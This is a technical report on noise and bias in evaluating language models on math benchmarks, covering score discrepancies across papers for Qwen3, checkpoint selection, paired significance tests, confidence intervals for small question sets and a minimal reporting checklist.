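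Arithmetic can also be a problem for large models. For *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) made templates from 248 grade-school problems and tested 18 models in nine languages. In English, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 all scored between 96% and 97% on the original problems. With new numbers, GPT-OSS lost 2.9 points, Gemini 13.7 and GPT-4.1 14.9. When the researchers instead changed the names and added an irrelevant sentence, Gemini lost only 2.2 points. Another language model classified the errors on the questions with new numbers and found arithmetic mistakes in 14.8% of Gemini's English answers. The researchers turned thinking mode off where they could, which may have hurt models that would otherwise have checked their calculations. GPT-OSS doesn't allow thinking to be turned off, so it ran at its lowest thinking setting.

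The same study compares models of different sizes within a family. When problems had new names and numbers and an added irrelevant sentence, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS lost an average of 14.7 points across the nine languages, and the 120-billion-parameter version lost 8.7. The Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters lost an average of 16.8, 16.9 and 17.0 points, which hardly supports Xu and colleagues' claim of the opposite trend in that family, with larger models losing more. As a share of its starting score, the smallest Gemma 3 model lost the most, at 34%, compared with 24% for the largest.

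Running code should help little when a model makes few arithmetic mistakes. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions and their originals. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy was 1.3 points lower on the GSM-Symbolic questions than on the originals. It went from right to wrong on 1.8% of the problems, so about 0.5% must have gone the other way. Two methods that let the model run code did no better.

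Arithmetic cannot explain the drops on MathRobust-LV, because the rewording left the numbers unchanged. Results for R1-Distill-1.5B and DeepScaleR suggest that a model's uncertainty may matter more than its size. DeepScaleR is R1-Distill-1.5B after reinforcement learning, which seems mainly to have made it more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. The two models are the same size and scored nearly the same on the original problems, but R1-Distill-1.5B lost 9.6 points after rewording and DeepScaleR lost only 3.4. The difference of 6.2 points has a standard error of about 3.5, so it could be due to chance. A firmer test would give both models many attempts at every question in each wording, to see whether the losses are concentrated on questions they solved only some of the time.

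## One model's scores across papers and leaderboards

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues listed a score of 25.6% on AIME 2024 for Qwen3-8B before any further training. The model's developers had reported 76.0% in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Both scores are averages over many attempts at the same 30 questions. Most of the gap comes from thinking mode, which was on for the 76.0% score and off for the 25.6% score. With thinking off, the developers reported 29.1%.

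*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a third set of scores, measured on the untrained models as starting points for its experiments. A dash in the table means the source does not give the setting alongside its results.

| Source | Thinking | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Token limit | Temperature, top-p | Attempts | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
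| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | on | 76.0 | 48.3 | 38,912 | 0.6, 0.95 | 64 | – |
| Adhinarta and colleagues | on | 75.6 | 46.7 | – | – | 12 | vLLM |
| Yang and colleagues | on | not tested | 45.3 | 38,912 | 0.7, 0.95 | 12 | verl |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | off | 29.1 | 13.4 | 38,912 | 0.7, 0.8 | 64 | – |
| Adhinarta and colleagues | off | 26.9 | 15.8 | – | – | 12 | vLLM |
| Yang and colleagues | off | 25.6 | 12.8 | 38,912 | 0.7, 0.95 | 12 | verl |

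Some settings are missing from the columns too. The model's makers sampled each token from only the 20 most probable. With thinking off, they also applied a presence penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Yang and colleagues list neither. The Open LLM Leaderboard has no independent score for the model, because Hugging Face retired it two months before the Qwen3 report came out.

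### The gaps that remain within one mode

Run-to-run noise can explain the differences between these scores, but question-sampling noise cannot, because all the scores come from the same 30 questions. If the standard deviation of a single run's score is about the same for Qwen3 as for R1-Distill-1.5B (4.8 points), the difference between an average of 12 attempts and an average of 64 has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

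With thinking on, the two scores for Qwen3-8B differ by 0.4 points. The three scores for Qwen3-1.7B span 3.0 points, about two standard errors. Chance could produce both differences.

With thinking off, the 3.5-point gap between 25.6 and 29.1 is harder to dismiss. Yang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B and used AIME 2025, and their scores are lower than the makers' in all six comparisons, by an average of 1.6 points. Adhinarta and colleagues tested four sizes on both exams. Some of their scores are above the makers' figures and some below, with an average 0.4 points lower. Something in Yang and colleagues' set-up therefore probably lowers scores a little. Possible causes include the missing presence penalty and the higher top-p, though Hochlehnert and colleagues found that raising top-p generally helped. The published settings are not enough to tell which is responsible.

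A gap of this size can change how large a reported gain appears. In Yang and colleagues' main results, ordinary reinforcement learning raises Qwen3-8B to 30.0 on AIME 2024, which is 4.4 points above their own baseline but only 0.9 above the makers' figure in the technical report. The first comparison is fairer because both scores come from the same procedure.

### Training that brings thinking back

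Even the label "thinking off" can mislead once a model has had more training. Adhinarta and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on worked solutions, and its AIME 2024 score rose by 38 points with thinking off (from 26.9 to 65.1) but by only 0.4 points with thinking on (from 75.6 to 76.0).

This is because the fine-tuned model had learned to reason at length even with thinking off, as its answers show. In that mode, the untrained model wrote about 3,600 tokens per answer and the fine-tuned one about 14,500, not far below the untrained model's 18,300 with thinking on. The chat template turns thinking off by inserting an empty thinking block before the answer. In 75% of its answers, the fine-tuned model later wrote a second marker closing that block, which usually meant it had reasoned at length before writing out a clean solution.

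Self-distillation results vary just as much. In every row below, the teacher is a copy of the model that received the full solution to each training problem, and the tests were run with thinking off.

| Study | Teacher's thinking | Checkpoint reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adhinarta and colleagues | on | best average over three test exams | 26.9 | 45.1 |
| Adhinarta and colleagues | off | best average over three test exams | 26.9 | 26.8 |
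| Yang and colleagues | off | best on AIME 2024 | 25.6 | 30.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | off | last | 25.6 | 10.6 |

The solution seems to matter little. When Adhinarta and colleagues withheld it from the thinking teacher, the trained model scored 57.6, higher than when the teacher had the solution. They conclude that the method mainly transfers thinking behaviour. The two studies also used different training problems and training lengths, so the teacher's mode does not explain every difference in the table. The last two rows, however, come from one training run and differ only in the checkpoint.

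### The best checkpoint, judged on the test

Reporting the best checkpoint biases scores upwards and also hides what happens later in training. Qwen3-8B averaged 36.9 on the five benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used. After self-distillation with short hints in place of full solutions, it averaged 38.8 at the best checkpoint and 26.2 at the last. The method therefore gains 1.9 points or loses 10.7, depending on which checkpoint is reported.

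Luck in choosing a checkpoint has far too small an effect to explain a fall of 12.6 points, so most of the fall must be a real decline. Yang and colleagues saw scores under self-distillation peak early and then drop with all four training seeds they tried. A user could get the better model only by stopping training at the right moment, and using test scores to choose that moment requires the answers to the test.

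The choice can also reorder methods. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on after training it with five methods. These are the averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023:

| Method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PreSO (their own) | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| RLCSD | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| RLSD | 58.2 | 54.9 |
| GRPO | 57.9 | 56.5 |
| OPSD (self-distillation) | 57.6 | 56.3 |

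PreSO scores highest whether the methods are compared at their best checkpoints or their final ones. But the ranking of the others changes. RLCSD and RLSD, two methods that combine self-distillation with rewards, score above GRPO and plain self-distillation at their best checkpoints and below both at the final ones.

Adhinarta and colleagues use a milder form of the same practice. They pick one checkpoint for all three exams, based on its average over four training seeds, but they pick separately for each thinking mode. If they had ten equally good checkpoints, and the noise were like R1-Distill-1.5B's, the chosen checkpoint's average would be about 0.6 points too high. That hardly affects a gain of 38 points. But with thinking on, one of their two versions of reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average only from 63.1 to 63.7, and selection alone could produce that gain.

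### Evaluation choices and the R1-Distill models

The table of Qwen3 scores also omits which copy of AIME 2024 each team used. The copies differ in how they handle questions with a diagram. Some include the drawing as code, some include it only where the solution needs it, and some leave it out. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that this choice alone moved scores by up to 3.9 points, and that models usually scored higher on copies with complete drawings.

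The study covers four R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers changed one evaluation choice at a time and, in most tests, averaged 64 attempts per question. They ran the standard set-up twice and judged whether a change mattered by comparing its effect with the difference between those two runs.

The differences between repeated runs probably understate the noise. On the two AIME exams, four of the eight differences rounded to 0.0 and two more to 0.1. Given R1-Distill-1.5B's noise, two independent averages of 64 attempts should typically differ by most of a point. The repeated runs may have been so close because the software started both from the same default seed, so that they shared most of their random draws. Whatever the reason, an effect larger than these differences could still be due to chance.

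The researchers compared the standard copies with four alternatives on four models, which makes 16 comparisons. If the choice of copy made no difference, chance alone would still make the largest of the 16 score differences about 1.8 points. The largest observed difference was 3.9 points, so the choice of copy probably does matter. Moving the instruction from after the question to before it changed scores by less than 2 points in eight comparisons, and chance could produce changes of about that size.

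Zhu and colleagues report much larger swings between seeds, and a small model with a favourable seed sometimes matched or beat a larger one. They had the model answer every question 16 times with the same seed and averaged the scores. But a model given the same seed tends to write the same answer each time. For R1-Distill-1.5B, the score stopped changing after the first attempt in 37 of 48 cases and after the second in the other 11. The averages were in effect single runs, so they varied like single runs. A published average over 16 attempts is informative only if the attempts used different random draws.

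The study's experiments show that evaluation choices can produce differences as large as some advertised improvements. They do not show that any developer chose settings to inflate scores, although the study's subtitle accuses developers of "strategic overclaiming". The unexplained gap between two sets of Qwen3 scores suggests that such differences can easily arise unintentionally.

### How often a ranking reverses

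People often rank models by score, and the ranking can change even when each score moves only a little. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models on 105 math problems, three times in each of four conditions. The problems were in English or Spanish, and the prompt either asked for step-by-step reasoning or did not. Of the twelve single-run rankings, ten put at least one pair of models in a different order from the majority result of the three runs in that condition.

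This is less alarming than it sounds, because eight models form 28 pairs and a single reversed pair counts, so two nearly equal models can make a whole ranking unstable. When the researchers tested whether the other models differed significantly from the leader, Grok-4, one run and three runs gave the same verdicts. They also say that averaging three runs removes the reversals, but this is true by definition, because they count reversals against the three-run result.

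In their reliability figures, stable differences between questions accounted for an average of about 68% of the variation in whether an answer was correct, and differences between runs accounted for the rest. This is close to the two-thirds to one-third split estimated for R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024. The large share from questions helps explain why going from one run to three reduced the standard error by only about 5%.

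The eight models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Opus 4, Grok-3 and Grok-4, none of which is known to be small. Grok-4's result changed between runs on about 10% of problems, and the GPT-4 models' results changed on about 35%. Small models may be at the less stable end of this range on contest problems, but Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues did not test this.

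The Qwen3 figures do contain a reversal between small models. With thinking on, the makers' AIME 2024 scores put Qwen3-8B ahead of Qwen3-4B, at 76.0 against 73.8. Adhinarta and colleagues measured 75.6 and 76.4, so the smaller model leads. Suppose that the makers' gap of 2.2 points is the true one on these questions, and that each model has a run-to-run noise of 4.8 points. The chance of seeing the wrong order then depends on the number of attempts:

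| Attempts per question | Chance that the 4B model comes out ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 12 | 13% |
| 64 | under 1% |

A reversal at 12 attempts is therefore unremarkable. It gives no reason to think that either team made a mistake.

### MathArena and new competitions

MathArena, a project by Balunovic and colleagues, avoids several of these problems by testing all models itself. It runs them on new competition questions soon after the questions come out, before they can enter the training data. Each model answers every question four times.

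For small models, the main advantage is that one team applies one procedure and has no trained model of its own to promote. Nobody picks a checkpoint by its test score, and two models do not get different copies of the exam. New questions also guard against contamination, but only for models that already existed when the competition took place. A model released a year later may have trained on the same problems. (Contamination cannot explain the spread in the Qwen3 table, since every row concerns the same models and questions.)

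A 30-question exam still has only 30 questions when a model attempts each one four times. If Qwen3-1.7B scored 48% on a new exam of this length, MathArena's formula, which treats the four attempts as independent, would give a 95% interval from 39% to 57%. If the extra attempts added no information, the interval would run from 30% to 66%. Four attempts are also too few to rank two close models reliably, as the 26% in the table above shows.

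Hard new contests also make weak models difficult to tell apart. On the February 2025 round of HMMT, Adhinarta and colleagues measured 4.4% for Qwen3-1.7B and 9.4% for Qwen3-8B, both with thinking off. With four attempts at each of 30 questions, those rates amount to about 5 and 11 correct answers out of 120. The gap is about six answers, and a single question that the larger model always solves and the smaller one never does would account for four of them.

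## What to report, and how to compare two models

The HMMT percentages of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B cannot show how strong the evidence is that the larger model is better, because that depends on which questions each model solved.

### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose model A solves 14 questions on a 30-question exam and model B solves 9, with one attempt at each question. The gap is 16.7 percentage points. The table shows two ways this gap could arise.

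| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 9 | 4 |
| Only A right | 5 | 10 |
| Only B right | 0 | 5 |
| Neither right | 16 | 11 |
| Standard error of the gap | 6.8 points | 12.5 points |
| p-value | 0.03 | 0.21 |

A paired comparison uses the questions on which the models disagree. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. In the first case, all five disagreements favour A. The probability that five tosses all land on the same side is 2/32, or about 0.06. McNemar's mid-p test counts the observed result at half weight, which gives 0.03. In the second case, A wins ten of 15 disagreements, which could easily be chance.

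The standard error comes from the same counts. On each question, the difference between the two marks is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. Let a and b be the shares of questions that only A and only B solve. The average difference is a − b and the average squared difference is a + b, so

SE = √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n)

Someone who knows only the scores, 46.7% and 30%, cannot tell the two cases apart.

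### How large a gap has to be

Most readers know only the models' scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers them a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, when two models have similar scores, the variance of the gap between their scores is close to p(1 − p)/n, the variance of a single model's score, where p is the score and n is the number of questions. The variance would be twice that if each model had answered a separate set of questions.

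The rule follows from a simple model of difficulty. Suppose both models have the same probability u of solving a given question. A hard exam then lowers both scores equally, so the gap between them contains only run-to-run noise. The variance of this noise is 2u(1 − u) per question. Wang found that u varies across questions roughly like a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which models solve most questions either nearly always or nearly never. For this distribution, u(1 − u) averages p(1 − p)/2, so the variance of the gap averages p(1 − p) per question.

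The rule fits DeepScaleR and R1-Distill-1.5B well. Their scores on AIME 2024 have standard deviations between runs of 6.6 and 4.8 points, so the gap between a single run of each has a standard deviation of 8.2 points. The rule gives 8.6 points at their average score of 33%.

For two models that score about 30% on 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.21/30), or 8.4 points. By the usual 5% standard, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A single run of each model therefore has to show a gap of about 16 points, or five questions. The number of questions at which a 3-point gap becomes significant is

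n = 0.21 × (1.96/0.03)² ≈ 900,

which is thirty years' worth of AIME questions.

An experiment planned to detect a 3-point gap needs a larger sample, because if the true gap is exactly 3 points, the measured gap will be smaller than that about half the time. Replacing 1.96 with 2.80 gives an 80% chance of a significant result and raises the required sample size to about 1,800.

Testing several training methods also requires a stricter threshold, since every comparison is another chance of a false positive. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends widening the intervals with Šidák's correction, which lowers the 5% false-positive limit for each comparison to 1 − 0.95^(1/m), where m is the number of comparisons. With seven methods the limit is 0.7%, and the 16-point threshold rises to about 22.

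### What extra runs buy

Extra runs reduce only part of the noise in a gap. Let R be the run-to-run noise of both models combined, and D the question-sampling noise that remains after pairing because the models find different questions hard. With k runs per question,

SE = √(D² + R²/k)

Wang measured the two parts using about 1,000 answers per model to each MATH-500 question. D was typically less than half of R. If D is exactly half of R, it accounts for a fifth of the variance of a single-run gap. The table shows how large a gap has to be under that assumption. The AIME column uses the proportion from MATH-500, so it is only a rough guide.

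| Runs per question | AIME, scores near 30% | MATH-500, scores near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 points | 4.4 points |
| 4 | 10.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 8.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 64 | 7.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Unlimited | 7.3 points | 2.0 points |

Most of the benefit of repeated runs comes from the first ten, the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend. The 3.9-point gap between Olmicro and Qwen3.5-4B on AIME 2026 would not be significant even with unlimited runs.

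DeepScaleR led R1-Distill-1.5B by 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025, with ten runs each. On the same assumption, the standard errors of these leads are about 4.6 and 4.2 points, so neither lead alone is quite significant when generalizing to other contest questions. The average lead across both exams is about 8 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is significant.

At scores near 30%, a 3-point gap becomes significant with one run on 900 questions or ten runs on about 250. Ten runs require about 2,500 answers from each model instead of 900, but 250 fresh contest questions are much easier to find than 900.

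Results for individual questions also give a better estimate of the noise. Many papers report the standard deviation of total scores over several runs of an exam. Wang instead calculates the variance between answers to the same question and averages it over the questions. In an example with 100 questions and five runs, the usual estimate had about 500 times the variance of Wang's.

A model's average score over repeated runs measures how often it is right on a single attempt, which may not be what a user needs. Suppose one model answers each question correctly 60% of the time and another 90% of the time. If each answers many times and submits its most common answer, both will score 100%. With enough runs, even a gap between 60% and 61% becomes statistically significant, so a small p-value does not mean the gap is large enough to matter.

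### Intervals for small question sets

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, is a normal approximation that Miller recommended in 2024. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on simulated benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every possible true score p that lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the measured score. The Bayesian interval treats all true scores as equally likely beforehand, which has the same effect as adding one right and one wrong answer to the results. Here are all three intervals for some possible results, in percent:

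| Correct answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 11.4 | 0.1 to 11.2 |
| 1 of 30 | −3.1 to 9.8 | 0.6 to 16.7 | 0.8 to 16.7 |
| 9 of 30 | 13.6 to 46.4 | 16.7 to 47.9 | 16.7 to 48.0 |
| 250 of 500 | 45.6 to 54.4 | 45.6 to 54.4 | 45.6 to 54.4 |

The choice of interval method makes no difference on MATH-500. It matters most for very low scores, which are common when small models attempt contest problems. If a model solves none of the problems, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if the model's true score were certain to be 0%.

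Arawjo ran a larger set of simulations to choose the default methods for evalstats, a free Python package for small evaluations. For a single score, the package also uses the Wilson interval. To compare two models on the same questions, it uses McNemar's mid-p test and the Bonett–Price interval. The Bonett–Price method adds one to the number of questions that only A solved, one to the number that only B solved and two to the total, then applies the paired formula. For the two cases at the start of this section, the interval runs from 0.4 to 30.9 points in the first and from −9.0 to 40.3 points in the second.

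For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method. In Arawjo's simulations with 30 questions, the 95% intervals from this method and from the Bonett–Price method both contained the true gap about 98% of the time. In the least favourable scenario, coverage fell to 89% for the Bayesian method and 92% for Bonett–Price. But the Bayesian method detected slightly more of the real differences, 24% against 20%, so the choice depends on whether it is worse to miss a real difference or to report an interval that excludes the true gap. Arawjo warns more strongly against the bootstrap, which redraws the questions at random many times and uses the spread of the results. Its standard version covered the true gap only 76% of the time with 30 questions.

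The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions, the length of a single AIME paper. Wang accepts the normal approximation above about 100 questions, while Bowyer and colleagues accept it only above a few hundred. None of the four benchmarks that recur in this report has a question count between those two thresholds.

A larger disagreement concerns repeated runs. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, estimate a separate probability for every question. If a model solves question i in s of k runs, the estimate is p_i = (s + 1)/(k + 2), and the score is the average over all n questions. The variance of the score is

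(1/n²) × sum of p_i(1 − p_i)/(k + 3)

This interval shrinks towards zero as the number of runs, k, grows, even on a 30-question exam, because it covers only run-to-run noise. For R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024, 64 runs would give roughly ±1 point, compared with ±13 points once question sampling is included.

The method also pulls scores towards 50%. A model that averages 30% over four runs gets an estimate of 36.7%, which is not comparable with another paper's plain average. The method ranks models in the same order as plain averaging (mean@k), so both share its main advantage, that rankings settle faster than with pass@k. Even so, the order of eleven models took an average of about 44 runs per question on HMMT 2025, and 27 on another contest, to match the order after 80 runs.

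### Prompts and settings that repeated runs leave out

Ten runs with the same prompt cannot show how the score would change with another prompt. Adding questions does not help either, since it only narrows the interval around that prompt's score. Messing (2026) argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that readers should treat intervals based only on repeated runs as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

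One of Messing's examples is Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only repeated runs of those tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing calculated new intervals that also account for the choice of tasks and of the harness, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools, and these overlap for all 16 pairs.

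Prompt effects can be much larger than the other sources of noise. When Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts, its scores had a standard deviation of 7.4 points, more than three times the standard error from a single run on 500 questions. But when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B with five paraphrases, the range was only 2 to 3 points.

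Messing averages only over interchangeable prompts, which share the same task, answer format and reasoning mode. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, four such prompts gave average scores between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses hit the length limit. Marking those responses wrong would have raised the prompt effects' share of the variance to 70%. An evaluator who sees a jump that large should correct the prompt or change the length limit before averaging.

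Varying the settings on purpose can be expensive. On a safety benchmark, Messing estimates that using three prompts, with three language models as judges, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much and cut it by only another 5%. Most of the reduction came from adding judges. A math benchmark with a rule-based checker has no such judges, so these estimates do not apply to it.

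For math, testing several prompts may take almost no extra computation. Five prompts with two runs each produce as many answers as one prompt with ten runs, and the average has about the same run-to-run noise. The extra work is writing the prompts and making sure the checker can read the answers to each. Messing's MMLU results support this approach: for a fixed number of answers, asking every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using more questions first and then more prompts. However, he tested large models through commercial services, and nobody has shown that the same proportions hold for small models on contest problems.

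A single prompt still makes sense for reproducing a published score, or for a user who will always run the model in one way. Several prompts give stronger evidence that one model is better at mathematics than another, provided both models receive the same ones, because a prompt that raises both scores equally doesn't change the difference between them.

### Each model's best settings or one common setting

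Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned temperature and top-p for each model, while other evaluators use the same values for all. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) bases this choice on the purpose of the evaluation. It is guidance for independent evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. Under this guidance, evaluators should always score every model's answers in the same way. To find out what a model is capable of, they may adapt the prompt and settings to it, since a result from a poorly suited prompt is weak evidence of its ability.

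The guidance recommends tuning on separate questions to avoid the bias from picking the best of several scores, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests starting with 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test. On AIME, that would leave six to nine test questions, and even with nine, the standard error at a score of 30% is 15 percentage points, so it works better to tune on older exams and test on a new one.

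When a paper evaluates a training method, putting equal effort into both models matters more than using identical settings. If the researchers try five prompts on the trained model, they should try the same five on the untrained one. Otherwise the measured gain can be inflated, like those reported for Qwen2.5-Math. Running both models at their makers' recommended settings and again at one common setting takes twice the computing time, but shows whether the result depends on the settings.

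### A minimal report

The table lists what another team needs to repeat a measurement or find out why its own result differs. The example describes an invented model tested on MATH-500.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Repository and exact revision; last checkpoint, chosen before testing |
| Questions | Repository and revision of the MATH-500 copy |
| Prompt and template | Full text, with a request for a boxed answer, inside the model's own chat template; no solved examples |
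| Mode | Thinking on |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top 20 tokens only, no presence penalty |
| Token limit | 32,768 |
| Truncation rate | 3.1% of answers reached the limit |
| Hardware and precision | One A100, BF16, batches of up to 32; name and version of the software |
| Answer checker | Math-Verify with its version number; a person read 50 rejected answers |
| Runs | Four per question, each with its own seed |
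| Score and interval | 62.0%; 95% interval 58.6 to 65.4, including question sampling |
| Outputs | Every answer and mark, available for download |

Readers need the truncation rate to judge whether the token limit could explain a low score. They also need to know which sources of variation the interval covers, since an interval from repeated runs alone would be narrower than one that includes other sources.

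The released outputs are the most useful item because they let other researchers compare a new model with the old one question by question, try a different checker, or separate the two kinds of noise without running the old model again. They take up little space. Qwen3-8B averaged 18,300 tokens per answer with thinking on, so ten runs of one AIME come to about 5.5 million tokens, or roughly 20 megabytes of text.

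### Official guidance, current practice and small budgets

Official guidance now includes most of these items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to run several trials per question, use a power calculation to choose the number of questions, and report the uncertainty. It also tells them to keep full logs and record the model version, code version, prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules. It advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This comparison is especially useful for people who run models on their own machines, because a faulty chat template or a compressed copy of the weights can lower a score without any visible error.

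The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted similar practices for voluntary use. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. In a separate 2026 report, NIST recommended mixed models, the statistical method used in the GSM-Symbolic re-analysis, and demonstrated the method on 22 large models.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure does not cover papers that train small models and test them on existing benchmarks, and practice may have improved since 2024. Bean and colleagues also ask researchers to check how much a required answer format affects scores and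 to validate the program that extracts the answers.

Cost may explain why some reports lack repeated runs, but not why they lack confidence intervals, which take a few lines of code. The international guidance leaves open which steps a team with little money should take first. The arithmetic suggests starting with recording the settings, releasing the outputs and running a paired test, which cost almost nothing. Computing time should then go first to more questions, for example from several years of contests, and next to a handful of runs spread over a few prompts. A team that can afford only one run on one AIME can still publish an honest result. If its model solves nine of the 30 questions, the team can report a score of 30% with a Wilson interval from 17% to 48%.
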